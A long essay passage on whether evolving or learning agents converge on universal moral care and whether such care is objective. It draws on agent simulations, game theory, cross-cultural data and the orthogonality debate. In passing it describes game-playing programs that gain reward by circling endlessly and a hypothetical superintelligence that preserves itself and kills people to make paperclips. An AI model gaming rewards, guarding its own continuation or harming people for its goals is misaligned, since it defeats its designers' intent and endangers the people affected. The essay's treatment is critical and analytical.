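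Judging others by oneself also has limits. When two agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the others couldn't tell, because each agent valued every apple by its own standard. When agents could see only part of the map, those that disliked inequality stopped cooperating successfully, partly because they reacted to differences that did not exist.

The experiment separates empathy from empathic concern unusually clearly. The agents learnt to estimate how others were doing, but the researchers supplied the preference that led them to use those estimates to help, and tuned its strength. The experiment shows that concern can lead to cooperation even when agents don't directly know others' rewards. It doesn't show where concern comes from, which the second premise has to explain.

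### Hunter-gatherers played by language models

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, used language models as the agents. In their simulated hunter-gatherer society, agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, talked, robbed, fought and had children. Most experiments used the model GPT-5-mini. Written instructions gave each agent one of four moral types, and children always inherited their parent's type:

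- Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat others in the same way.
- Kin-focused agents care only about their relatives.
- Selfish agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.

Each run began with two agents of each type. There were 20 runs in four settings. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

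| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful food** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less time to communicate** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hidden moral types** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality survived most reliably and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness. This fits the overall results, in which universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. The pattern is less consistent within individual settings. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents did best and reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. Each of the other settings had only four runs, so a single run could account for the difference between three survivals and two.

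The simulation suggests two reasons why kindness might succeed. First, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as competitors, especially when food was scarce. Second, universal agents help everyone, so they avoid the delays and mistakes that come with judging others. This could explain why they survived in all four runs with hidden types, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents.

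The instructions specified the moral types, and Zhou and colleagues accept that each agent's behaviour followed from them. They treat only which type survives as the result. But the definitions affected survival too. Newborns started with little health and usually needed food from a parent, so selfish families were at a disadvantage even before any adult refused to cooperate with another. The selfish agents also behaved very differently from Geng and colleagues' learners, which optimised only their own rewards and still cooperated when it benefited them.

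The language model is another source of the agents' morality, because it learnt from human writing, which is full of stories about generous and selfish people. When it plays a selfish hunter who attacks a rival, it may be reproducing what people expect selfish characters to do. Zhou and colleagues got similar results with two other language models in the setting with plentiful food, where kin-focused agents were again the most successful. But these models were trained on much the same human culture, so the similar results cannot show that agents without that culture would develop the same morality.

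### Whether such models contain morality

Even if all these agents had learnt to cooperate without help, it would still be unclear whether they had acquired morality in the empirical sense, which includes guilt and indignation. The philosopher Mikhail Volkov discusses this problem for evolutionary models in *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026).

Volkov starts from two objections. The philosopher Justin D'Arms complained in 2000 that modellers had not said what they were explaining. If they meant behaviour that benefits others to the agent's own detriment, bees show it too. If they meant human morality, their models left out guilt and similar motives, and implied that people don't need them, since an agent that demands too much could learn from its losses alone. J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built such models himself, went further in 2007. He argued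 that any model of this kind could equally describe creatures that only behave as if they were moral. Volkov illustrates this with people who would act as we do but without any moral motive, because they recite their rules each morning, including when to punish, and follow them for the success this brings.

Volkov replies by choosing a definition of morality that a model can represent. On this view, called emotionism, moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. An emotion here is a mechanism that is triggered by a certain kind of situation and makes a certain kind of action more likely. For example, another agent's defection triggers anger, which makes punishment more likely. Whether a population is moral then depends on what influences its members' choices, not on how often they cooperate.

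Volkov tested the idea with 200 agents, some of them prone to anger, playing prisoner's dilemmas on a network. In one version, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1, while two cooperators get 3 each. An angry victim loses a further 1 from distress. If it punishes the offender, it loses 0.5 but gains 2 in satisfaction, and the offender loses 2. That leaves the offender with 2, less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating. Over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, this version produced stable mixtures of cooperators with and without anger. With other values, some populations consisted entirely of agents prone to anger, even though some of those agents defected. By Volkov's definition those populations were moral, just as people who feel guilty about cheating still have a morality.

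The model may partly assume the success of anger that it is meant to explain. A victim that punishes ends up with 1.5, more than the 1 that a calm victim gets, but only because the model counts satisfaction as part of the payoff. Without distress and satisfaction, the punishing victim would have 0.5. Agents change type by comparing payoffs, and these appear to include the emotional terms. Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger and offers it only to show that such modelling is possible.

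Alexander could also object that a psychopath might learn to imitate the whole mechanism. Volkov accepts that this objection can always be made, but thinks it becomes less plausible as models grow more detailed and realistic. His reply works only for someone who accepts that anything with the mechanism also has the emotion.

On that view, concern for others could also be a mechanism that responds to another's need and makes helping more likely. Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents have something like it, though their designers put it there. Wang and colleagues' agents are closer to what the second premise describes, because selection shaped their inner rewards. But those rewards depend on how well the players are doing, and an agent might help others because inequality lowers its reward, without wanting their good for its own sake.

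None of these experiments shows that its agents feel anything. A reward is a number that changes an agent's later behaviour, and calling it pleasure does not show that the agent enjoys it. Volkov concedes that computational models cannot capture what emotions feel like. He thinks the real puzzle about morality is why people are motivated to act against their own interests, and that a model can address this without explaining feeling. If caring about another has to be felt, these experiments can show how helping develops but not whether the agents care.

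## Whether separate populations would arrive at the same morality

Even if selection or learning makes agents care, two separate populations might come to care about different things. The third premise is that they would arrive at the same morality whatever goals they began with. For the two troops of monkeys, this could mean that both cooperate in some way, that both follow the same rules, such as that a monkey must call the others when it finds a fruit tree, or that both care about every creature that can feel, including the lizards they eat. The larger argument needs this universal care, and evidence that populations agree on cooperation or on rules would not establish it. Agreement on rules is already doubtful, because repeated games have many stable bargains.

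### Eyes, trade and survival

Cooperation, like eyesight, is useful in many places, so we can reasonably expect it to evolve repeatedly. But eyes that evolved separately differ. A fly's eye has hundreds or thousands of tiny lenses where a human eye has one, and bees see ultraviolet patterns on petals that we can't. Some fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes. If morality resembles eyesight, many populations will cooperate, but in different ways, and they will stop where cooperation no longer helps. *Alien Axiology* takes the analogy further and predicts that most intelligent aliens would look roughly human because walking upright needs the fewest limbs, although it also counts dolphins, which have no legs, among the intelligent animals.

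Trade can widen moral concern. Wright (2010) argues in *Ethics for Extraterrestrials* that technology has drawn distant groups into relationships from which both can gain, and that people acknowledge each other's humanity when this benefits them. His example is American prejudice against the Japanese, which declined after the Second World War as Japan changed from an enemy into a trading partner and ally. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Peter Singer, who gives more of the credit to reason and thinks moral concern could grow to include all sentient beings. On Wright's account, concern grows only as far as mutual benefit does. He recognises this problem and asks why a species that could plunder another planet would be kind to its inhabitants.

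Wright answers that the species would first have to survive its own weapons. Any species probably gains the means to destroy its planet well before the means to leave its solar system. One that reached other stars might therefore have learnt to see things from its enemies' point of view, and its respect for sentient life might then extend to us. Wright concedes that most species would fail this test. A species could also survive without such empathy, if one government conquered the planet and disarmed everybody else, or if rivals kept the peace out of fear. Even a species that had learnt sympathy for its own members might still treat other species as people treat chickens.

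### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Anthropologists' records can be used to test whether human societies share at least some moral rules. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human life. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would consider them good.

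Curry and colleagues took 60 societies from a sample covering all the main regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The team gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements by discussion.

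This produced 962 observations, of which 961 were positive.

| Behaviour | Paragraphs that present it as good | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| **Respecting others' property** | 218 | 54 |
| **Helping family** | 214 | 47 |
| **Reciprocating** | 151 | 43 |
| **Respecting superiors** | 133 | 35 |
| **Helping one's group** | 127 | 44 |
| **Being brave** | 101 | 32 |
| **Dividing a disputed resource** | 17 | 9 |

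The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer found that they admired open theft as a sign of dominance, but seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property favourably.

The study found approval of 4.4 of the seven behaviours in the average society, and found no behaviour that was approved of in all 60. Some of the gaps are probably due to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs of text also showed approval of more behaviours. The study is therefore good evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviours, and weaker evidence that every society praises them. The coding also made positive results more likely, because it counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval.

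Societies that agree on such broad headings can still disagree a great deal. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own one another. A society that punishes anyone who helps a slave escape could therefore count as respecting property. They also had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong, in a comment published with the study, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both valued family and justice, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes.

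Another objection is that the study looked only for cooperative behaviour. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that to show that morality is cooperation, one must also show that people don't moralise other things, and they plainly seem to moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, for example. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the example of the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they think has nothing to do with cooperation and has caused great suffering. Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may turn out to be cooperative after all. Adultery breaks an agreement between partners, for instance, and people may protect cows because they regard them as family. They present these explanations as hypotheses to test. But if regarding a cow as family is enough to make a rule cooperative, it is hard to say which rule would count against the theory.

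The study also can't show what other species would value. Eyes are strong evidence of convergence because they evolved in separate lineages. The 60 societies are all human and inherited the same long childhood, dependence on a group and much the same emotions. Neighbouring societies also copy one another. Curry and colleagues chose a sample that reduces the effect of this copying, but say that it does not remove it.

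The seven behaviours also fall short of universal care. The coders counted revenge, favouritism towards one's own group and going to war for it as forms of cooperation. They found ample praise for generosity but left most of it out, because the records seldom showed whether the generosity was towards relatives, friends or people in general. Curry and colleagues' theory also predicts that people will regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. If the theory is right, human beings agree on a morality that gives outsiders little protection.

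### Killing brothers and eating children

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He had hardly any doubt that unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. He still thought these people would have a conscience and would regret following the wrong impulse.

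Real honeybees show how selection could lead to such duties. Workers sometimes lay eggs that would hatch into males, and other workers eat most of them. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons but only about 0.15 to other workers' sons. A worker who eats these eggs therefore makes room for her brothers, who are more closely related to her. In autumn, when males are no longer useful, the workers drive their brothers out of the hive to die. *Alien Axiology* attributes killing within the colony to low intelligence and predicts that intelligent species would outgrow it. But Darwin's imaginary bees are as intelligent as we are, and when they reflect on their instincts, they conclude that the killing is right.

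In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a human crew meets aliens that produce far more young than they can feed. Any parent would gain by sparing its own offspring, so the aliens' ancestors could live together only if every parent ate most of its young and the group punished parents that refused. The aliens now build starships but still regard this practice as the core of morality, although the young are conscious and suffer. A third species is appalled by the aliens, and also by humans for letting their children feel pain, and wants to alter both species so that the suffering stops. It cares about every sentient being, but most of the human characters dread the changes it plans to make to them.

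A story can't show what would evolve, but its starting point resembles a real case. Smith and Kurzban mention the burying beetle, which kills some of its larvae and feeds them to the rest. If beetles like these became intelligent and social, they might well come to admire parents who did this without hesitating.

Humans, bee-people and child-eaters have different moralities, although individuals in all three populations give up private advantages for the sake of others, feel bad when they fail to, and turn on those who cheat. A defender of the third premise could say that they all follow one principle, to do one's part in what keeps the group going, and that only their circumstances differ. But they agree on this principle only because it doesn't specify what one's part is. Suppose a parent hides a child from the others to save its life. Humans would call this love, and the aliens would call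 it theft from the group. Populations that judge the same act in opposite ways have different moralities, even if they share a general principle.

The defender can accept this and say that killing brothers really is right for bee-people. This is consistent, but the defender then has to give up universal care, since the brothers can feel too.

### Which moral principles survive selection

The cases so far have been imaginary. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) uses an economic model to study more systematically which moral principles selection would preserve. It starts from the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who argue that human moral judgements rest on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The model represents each foundation as a rule that gives an agent extra satisfaction from certain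 outcomes.

| Principle | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| **Care** | Whatever leaves the other player best off |
| **Fairness** | The most equal outcome |
| **Loyalty** | Helping a player who cooperates and harming one who doesn't |
| **Authority** | Coming out as far ahead of the other as possible |
| **Sanctity** | Cooperating, whatever the other does |

Agents meet at random in pairs, and each can see the other's preferences. They choose actions based on their own payoff plus the moral reward, but only the payoff affects how well they reproduce. A principle is stable if rare newcomers with different preferences can't do better than the agents who hold it.

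In the monkeys' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two helpers get 2 each, and a monkey that refuses a helper gets 3. The moral reward for mutual help must be exactly 1 to make up the difference. If it is smaller, the monkeys refuse to help each other. If it is 1.5, the residents will always help even a newcomer that helps only seven times in ten. That newcomer averages 2.3, while the residents get 2 from each other. Avataneo and colleagues observe that newcomers without morals will take over a society in which meekness overrides everything else. To survive, the residents must help those who fully cooperate and refuse anyone who falls short.

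Care fails altogether in another game, in which two monkeys meet at a fruit tree. If they share, each gets 3. If one seizes the tree and the other gives way, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If they fight, both get 0. A caring monkey gives way to a bully because fighting would leave both worse off. Bullies therefore get 4 from each meeting with a carer, while carers get only 3 from sharing with each other, so bullies spread. A monkey that dislikes inequality strongly enough will fight, and the bully gets nothing. Only fairness and loyalty are stable in this type of game, and Avataneo and colleagues found that both are stable in every type of game that allows a stable principle.

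In almost every game, at least two of the five principles are stable, so agents in identical circumstances can hold different moralities indefinitely. Where both players do best by making the same choice, all five are stable, including authority, which in this model is a preference for being ahead of the other player. Different principles can also produce the same behaviour, so an observer could see two troops treat their members identically and not know that one acted from care and the other from sanctity. The model therefore offers some support for convergence on a small family of principles, but little for convergence on one. It also doesn't show that the surviving principles are good for the group, since a principle is stable whenever it doesn't put its holders at a disadvantage against newcomers.

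The results depend heavily on the assumption that agents can see what others value. When agents can see this only most of the time, the fruit-tree game has no stable preferences, and in one version of the model neither does the prisoner's dilemma. Avataneo and colleagues also had to define loyalty without groups and authority without ranks. They tested two predictions with survey data and found that countries with stronger markets had more sanctity and less care. But they measured sanctity by how far people ranked values such as free speech above low prices, which has little to do with what most people mean by the word.

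### What protects the weak

In all these games, cooperation benefits each player because the other can help or harm it. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice exists because it is useful to both sides. The lizards on the monkeys' island are in this position. They can't share food, give warnings or take revenge, so none of the routes to cooperation applies to them. A monkey might still feel sorry for a lizard if its sympathy for other monkeys carries over, and there is little selection against such feelings while they don't affect what the monkey eats.

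*Alien Axiology* argues that a strong species should spare weaker ones for fear of a still stronger species, since an infinite universe will always contain one.

Restraint can be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces the risk of a later disaster. Suppose that a species would gain 10 units by plundering a weaker one, and would lose 1,000 if a stronger one later plundered it. Restraint is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point. But this requires that a stronger species arrives, finds out how the first one behaved, and spares it as a result. If each of these has a probability of one in ten, given the ones before it, restraint reduces the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to justify it.

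It is also unclear why the newcomers would reward restraint. They are strong enough to take what they want, and would hold back only if they feared someone stronger. If the strongest species within reach knows its position, it has no one to fear and can plunder the second strongest however that species has behaved. The second strongest then has no reason for restraint either, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker species in turn. However, no species can be sure that it is the strongest, and this uncertainty gives even the strongest some reason for restraint. An infinite universe adds less to that reason than it seems to, because a stronger species too far away ever to arrive is no threat.

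Fear can also lead to violence. *Alien Axiology* imagines aliens who promise not to harm humanity and then kill billions of people because they calculate that humans would one day become dangerous. The essay condemns them as cowards who trust predictions too much, but by its own argument, every species should consider who might be stronger later, and one way to act on that is to destroy possible rivals while they are weak. The essay also notes that Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which the galaxy is a war of all against all, ends with two hostile species forced to cooperate by a stalemate like that between nuclear powers. In such a stalemate, however, the weaker side is safe because it has gained the means to destroy the other.

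The essay limits itself to how highly intelligent species deliberately treat one another, which leaves out most of the sentient beings we know of. Humans intentionally kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, and the thought of a stronger species has not reduced that number.

### Values that win by consuming

Kindness to the weak might survive if it took few enough resources, but in a long competition even small differences in growth add up. Suppose that two troops of monkeys start with equal numbers and have unlimited room to spread. One gives some of its fruit to injured members who will never repay it, and grows by 9% in each generation. The other lets its injured members starve and grows by 10%. After 500 generations, only about one monkey in a hundred belongs to the kinder troop.

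In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would suffer this fate in the very long run. He separated two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons and so would both gain from an enforceable agreement. The second, which is harder, arises when one side's values themselves put it at a disadvantage.

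There is an argument that separate populations need not arrive at the same morality, because agents with different goals can use the same strategy to gain resources. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happiness and a rival wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need resources before they can do so, so the agent that wants happiness can copy everything the rival does until it decides what to make. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption.

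The assumption fails against agents with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something, even for paperclips, would be unwilling to copy them. Bargaining with the locusts wouldn't work either, because burning the galaxy is what they want. Good agents may also be handicapped because they refuse to lie, have frail dependants to protect, or stop to consider whether a winning strategy causes suffering.

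Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might not be empty. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they would be conscious. They might also keep learning, and cooperate where it is useful. He is more doubtful that they would be nice to the weak. Competition would push every population towards the same values, which is convergence of a kind, but they would keep only as much care as helped them to expand.

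Carlsmith describes a possibility but does not estimate how likely it is. He says much depends on the physics of space travel, on which he is no expert. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage in space, so locusts could not easily take what others already held. In that case, caring populations could survive in their own regions for as long as they could defend them, but the locusts would remain permanently in neighbouring regions.

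If attackers have the advantage, the only remedies Carlsmith sees are preventing such values from arising or limiting their spread. He thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, although the power to do it could become tyrannical. Competition would not produce this restraint, so agents who already cared about the weak would have to choose to impose it.

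## Objective goals and arbitrary goals

Suppose separate populations did all come to care about every creature that can feel. According to the fourth premise, a disposition that agents reach in this way is not arbitrary, and so it is objective. "Arbitrary" and "objective" each have several meanings, and the premise is much more plausible on some than on others.

### Four meanings of "objective"

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. One agent's final goal might be to make paperclips, and another's might be to relieve pain. Someone who calls either goal objective could mean that it is shared, useful, factual or binding.

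A goal is shared if all agents of some kind have it. Almost all humans want relief from their own pain, though fewer want to relieve everyone's. But if a factory built a thousand machines that wanted only paperclips, those machines would share a goal too.

A goal is useful if pursuing it helps with almost any other goal. Making paperclips helps with few other goals. Relieving its own pain is more useful to an agent, because an agent in agony can do little else. Relieving someone else's pain helps an agent's other plans only if that person's recovery helps them. Acquiring energy and knowledge is more useful than making paperclips or relieving pain.

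A goal is factual if it depends on facts that are stance-independent, meaning they hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The number of paperclips in a box is a stance-independent fact, and so is whether an injured dog is still in pain, but these facts show only whether an agent has achieved its goal. The stronger claim is that pain is bad as a matter of stance-independent fact. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts of this kind, but hardly anyone believes that there is such a fact about the value of paperclips.

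Finally, a goal is binding if it gives every agent a reason to pursue it, whatever that agent wants. If relieving pain is binding, the paperclip-maker has a reason to stop a press that is crushing someone's hand, even if stopping means fewer paperclips and nobody would punish it for continuing. Making paperclips would be binding only if people who don't care about paperclips also had some reason to make them.

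Convergence would make caring shared, and it would probably have happened because caring was useful. The larger argument works only if caring is factual in the stronger sense, and probably binding too. Agreement can be evidence of a fact when the fact explains the agreement. Two surveyors who measure a mountain separately get the same height because the mountain really is that high. But if populations agree because caring agents left more offspring, we can explain their agreement without mentioning any moral fact.

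### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

A goal can be arbitrary because it has no cause, because it has no justification, or because an agent could replace it with another goal without making an error.

Both goals have a cause. A programmer gave the machine its goal of making paperclips, and natural selection gave people their sympathy. But knowing what caused a goal doesn't tell us whether to pursue it, just as knowing that selection gave people a taste for sugar doesn't tell them whether to eat more of it.

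Justification is harder. An office worker can justify wanting paperclips by pointing to a pile of loose papers, but a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can give no further reason. If someone asks why we want pain to stop, we say that it hurts, and we have little to add if they ask why that matters. A realist thinks the badness of pain is justification enough, while a sceptic thinks we have run out of reasons, as the machine did.

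If someone reprogrammed the machine to want staples, it need not be wrong about anything. If a brain injury made a nurse want to cause pain, she might still be right about every ordinary fact, but most people would say that she had gone wrong. If it is a stance-independent fact that pain is bad, she is mistaken about that fact or ignoring it. If there is no such fact, she is cruel and dangerous but has not made an error.

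The story of the monkeys shows that caring can have a cause. To establish objectivity, the fourth premise also has to show that caring is justified and that agents who don't care are making an error.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would not necessarily come to see that goal as pointless, however intelligent it was. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve ends. He accepts some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

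The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) describes a "motivating belief objection", according to which some true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. If intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, and some of these are about moral facts, a very intelligent paperclip-maker might discover that pain is bad and start to relieve it.

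Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully comprehends them must be motivated to act on them. An agent might be superb at planning yet lack some faculty that it needs to comprehend those facts. He compares it to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his painful dental work for Tuesdays, although he would try to cancel each appointment when the day came.

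This allowance matters for the fourth premise. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, an essay that examines Bostrom's passage in detail, starts with the passage's supposition that moral internalism is true, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. If internalism is true and there are moral facts, an agent that grasped those facts could not be indifferent to them. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with relieving pain being an objective goal. It implies only that skill at planning need not lead an agent to that conclusion.

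In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. About 65% accept or lean towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. About 41% accept or lean towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging something to be wrong motivates you not to do it, and 45% towards the opposing view. Dung considers an argument that if both realism and internalism are true, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, could discover the moral truths and would then want to act on them. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be just as intelligent and dangerous.

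The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, more modestly, that agents may learn to respond to evidence and to morally relevant features of a situation together. Dung answers that an agent can be good at working out what it ought to do without wanting to do it. This shows that an intelligent agent could be immoral, but Railton was concerned with what is likely. On likelihood, Dung points out that reinforcement learning can train programs to pursue almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learnt to collect points by going round in circles forever. He leaves open whether such simple rewards could teach a program all the abilities a superintelligence would need.

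### Goals that are useful to nearly everyone

Bostrom also thinks that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. For instance, the paperclip-maker and the pain-reliever both have a reason to keep existing, because neither can achieve much once it is gone. In 2008 a blogger known as Roko proposed that goals of this kind were the objective ones. He called them universal instrumental values and defined them as whatever an agent must pursue to achieve anything else. He thought people should adopt them as final goals.

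Richard Hollerith had a similar idea, which he called goal system zero. An agent following it would make the pursuit of goals more secure, probably by sending machines away from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would also improve our knowledge of physics and cosmology. If Roko and Hollerith were right, the larger argument could be shorter, since cooperation is useful to almost any agent that lives among others of similar strength.

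Yudkowsky replied to Roko the same year. A car is useful for getting to a dinner party or a chocolate shop, so almost any agent has a reason to travel. But someone who made travel a final goal would drive around with no destination. Similarly, a pain-reliever that came to value energy for its own sake would regard every operation in its hospital as a loss. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had listed creativity but not driving because Roko already found creativity appealing.

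One reader suggested adding the destruction of all other agents to the list, since they might get in the way. Another replied that this usually takes more resources than it is worth. If that is the only objection, peace belongs on the list only while that remains true.

Sharing instrumental goals can also set agents against each other. A critic, Carl, imagined one agent that wants as much pleasure as possible in the world and another that wants as much suffering as possible. Both want power and resources, so each wants the other to have less. Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered on its own. But the thirty monkeys on the island compete for fruit because they all want it.

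Yudkowsky also questioned whether Roko's values were especially objective. Once we decide which agents to count, the number who would find a goal useful is a matter of fact. So is the amount of pain in a hospital, or the number of paperclips. If that makes a goal objective, Roko's values are no more objective than goals about pain or paperclips. The difference is that Roko cared whether most agents would pursue something, and a paperclip-maker would not. Yudkowsky called this kind of standard a framework, and argued that people easily notice other people's frameworks but overlook their own.

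Roko objected that this set an impossible test. Anyone can build a machine that answers "I disagree" to every argument, so if a morality had to persuade all possible minds, none could be objective. The point is fair for facts, because a broken calculator doesn't cast doubt on arithmetic. But it doesn't support Roko's own proposal, because being useful as a means is still no reason to want something as an end. Roko later accepted most of the criticism and wrote that a liking for universal goals is itself a preference that one could reject.

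### Whether a sentient mind would see through its goals

The agents in the larger argument are sentient, and a commenter in the 2008 debate thought that sentience would make a decisive difference. The commenter argued that a machine without feelings might fill the world with paperclips, but a sentient machine that could rewrite itself would examine its goals, see that they were arbitrary and give them up. The commenter cited Buddhist meditation as evidence that even humans can become less driven by their desires.

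Another commenter replied that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it already has. Suppose a machine expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and none if it switches to relieving pain. The machine judges its options by the number of paperclips, so switching is the worst choice available. It may know that a programmer chose its goal on a whim, but this will matter to it only if it already wants its goals to have a better origin. Similarly, people who take up meditation usually do so because they already want something from it, such as peace of mind.

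Bostrom agrees that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals, but he describes exceptions. In one, which resembles Frank's account of conscience, an agent whose goals are visible to potential partners may gain by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. In another, an agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate. Life among other agents can therefore change what an agent ultimately wants. But the agent makes the change to serve the goals it already had, so it could adopt loyalty to a gang for the same reason it could adopt compassion.

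A later forum essay argues that enough knowledge would make any conscious agent moral, and illustrates this with two buttons. One saves you from terrible suffering, and the other saves a stranger from the same suffering. Whatever you do about the stranger, you will feel no guilt, pity or satisfaction. The author hopes readers would press both, and takes this to suggest that knowing what suffering is like can motivate an agent without empathy.

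However, readers who press the second button probably cared about strangers before they heard of it, and promising them that they won't feel guilty doesn't take that concern away. Someone who presses only the first button may know just as much about suffering. People with psychopathy are perhaps the closest real test. They have felt pain and know that others feel it too, but this knowledge often doesn't move them.

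The commenter who expected sentient machines to see through their goals also expected them to be kinder than people, because their ancestors would not have had to struggle to survive. This conflicts with the larger argument, in which the struggle to survive makes agents kind.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares above all about making heaps of the correct size. Its members can't say what makes a size correct, but the reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. An early leader declared that 91 was correct, and his followers built many heaps of 91 pebbles. Over the centuries, educated pebble-sorters came to doubt this and eventually scattered the heaps, because 91 is 7 × 13. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended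 when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

Some pebble-sorters wrongly conclude from these disputes that correctness is only a matter of fashion. The number 91 would not be prime even if everyone believed it was. Most pebble-sorters wrongly assume that a superintelligent machine would make only correct heaps, because they have noticed that more intelligent and better educated pebble-sorters make better ones. The machine would certainly know which numbers are prime, but it would build prime heaps only if that were one of its goals.

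All pebble-sorters share a final goal, they come to agree as they learn more, and stance-independent facts settle their disputes, but none of this gives humans any reason to sort pebbles. Similarly, if separate populations all came to care about others, that goal could be just as widely shared without binding anyone else.

*Are Sentient Pebblesorters Possible?*, a forum post from 2026, doubts that a sentient being could have a fixed final goal like sorting pebbles into prime heaps. It suggests that valuing itself matters most to us, and that the particular things we value change. *On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)* makes the stronger claim that our desires have always been about experiences. In that case, a pebble-sorter wants the satisfaction it gets from prime heaps, and might look for it elsewhere once it understood this.

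But many parents would refuse a drug that made them certain their children were well while the children starved, which suggests that they want more than an experience. And even if a pebble-sorter wanted only experiences, it might want only its own, and it would need a further reason to care about anyone else's.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that human morality is arbitrary. In another essay from August 2008, he imagined five people who find a pie in the woods. One of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. The others don't have to treat this as an equally good theory of fairness, because "fair" already has a meaning, and Dennis can't change it by refusing to agree. Yudkowsky argued that "right" likewise already refers to things such as sentient beings living, being happy and controlling their own lives. The pebble-sorters have a different standard, which he called "p-right"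 and which refers to prime heaps. Humans and pebble-sorters want different things but don't disagree about any fact, since both can agree that relieving pain is right and that sorting pebbles is p-right.

On this view, people should relieve pain because doing so is right, not because humans happen to want to. Yudkowsky therefore denied that he was a relativist. He also saw no reason to pursue whatever is favoured by natural selection, which does nothing to numb a dying gazelle's pain even when the pain no longer serves any purpose. He thought that compassion might well be common among evolved species, but that it was right for reasons unrelated to how often it evolved.

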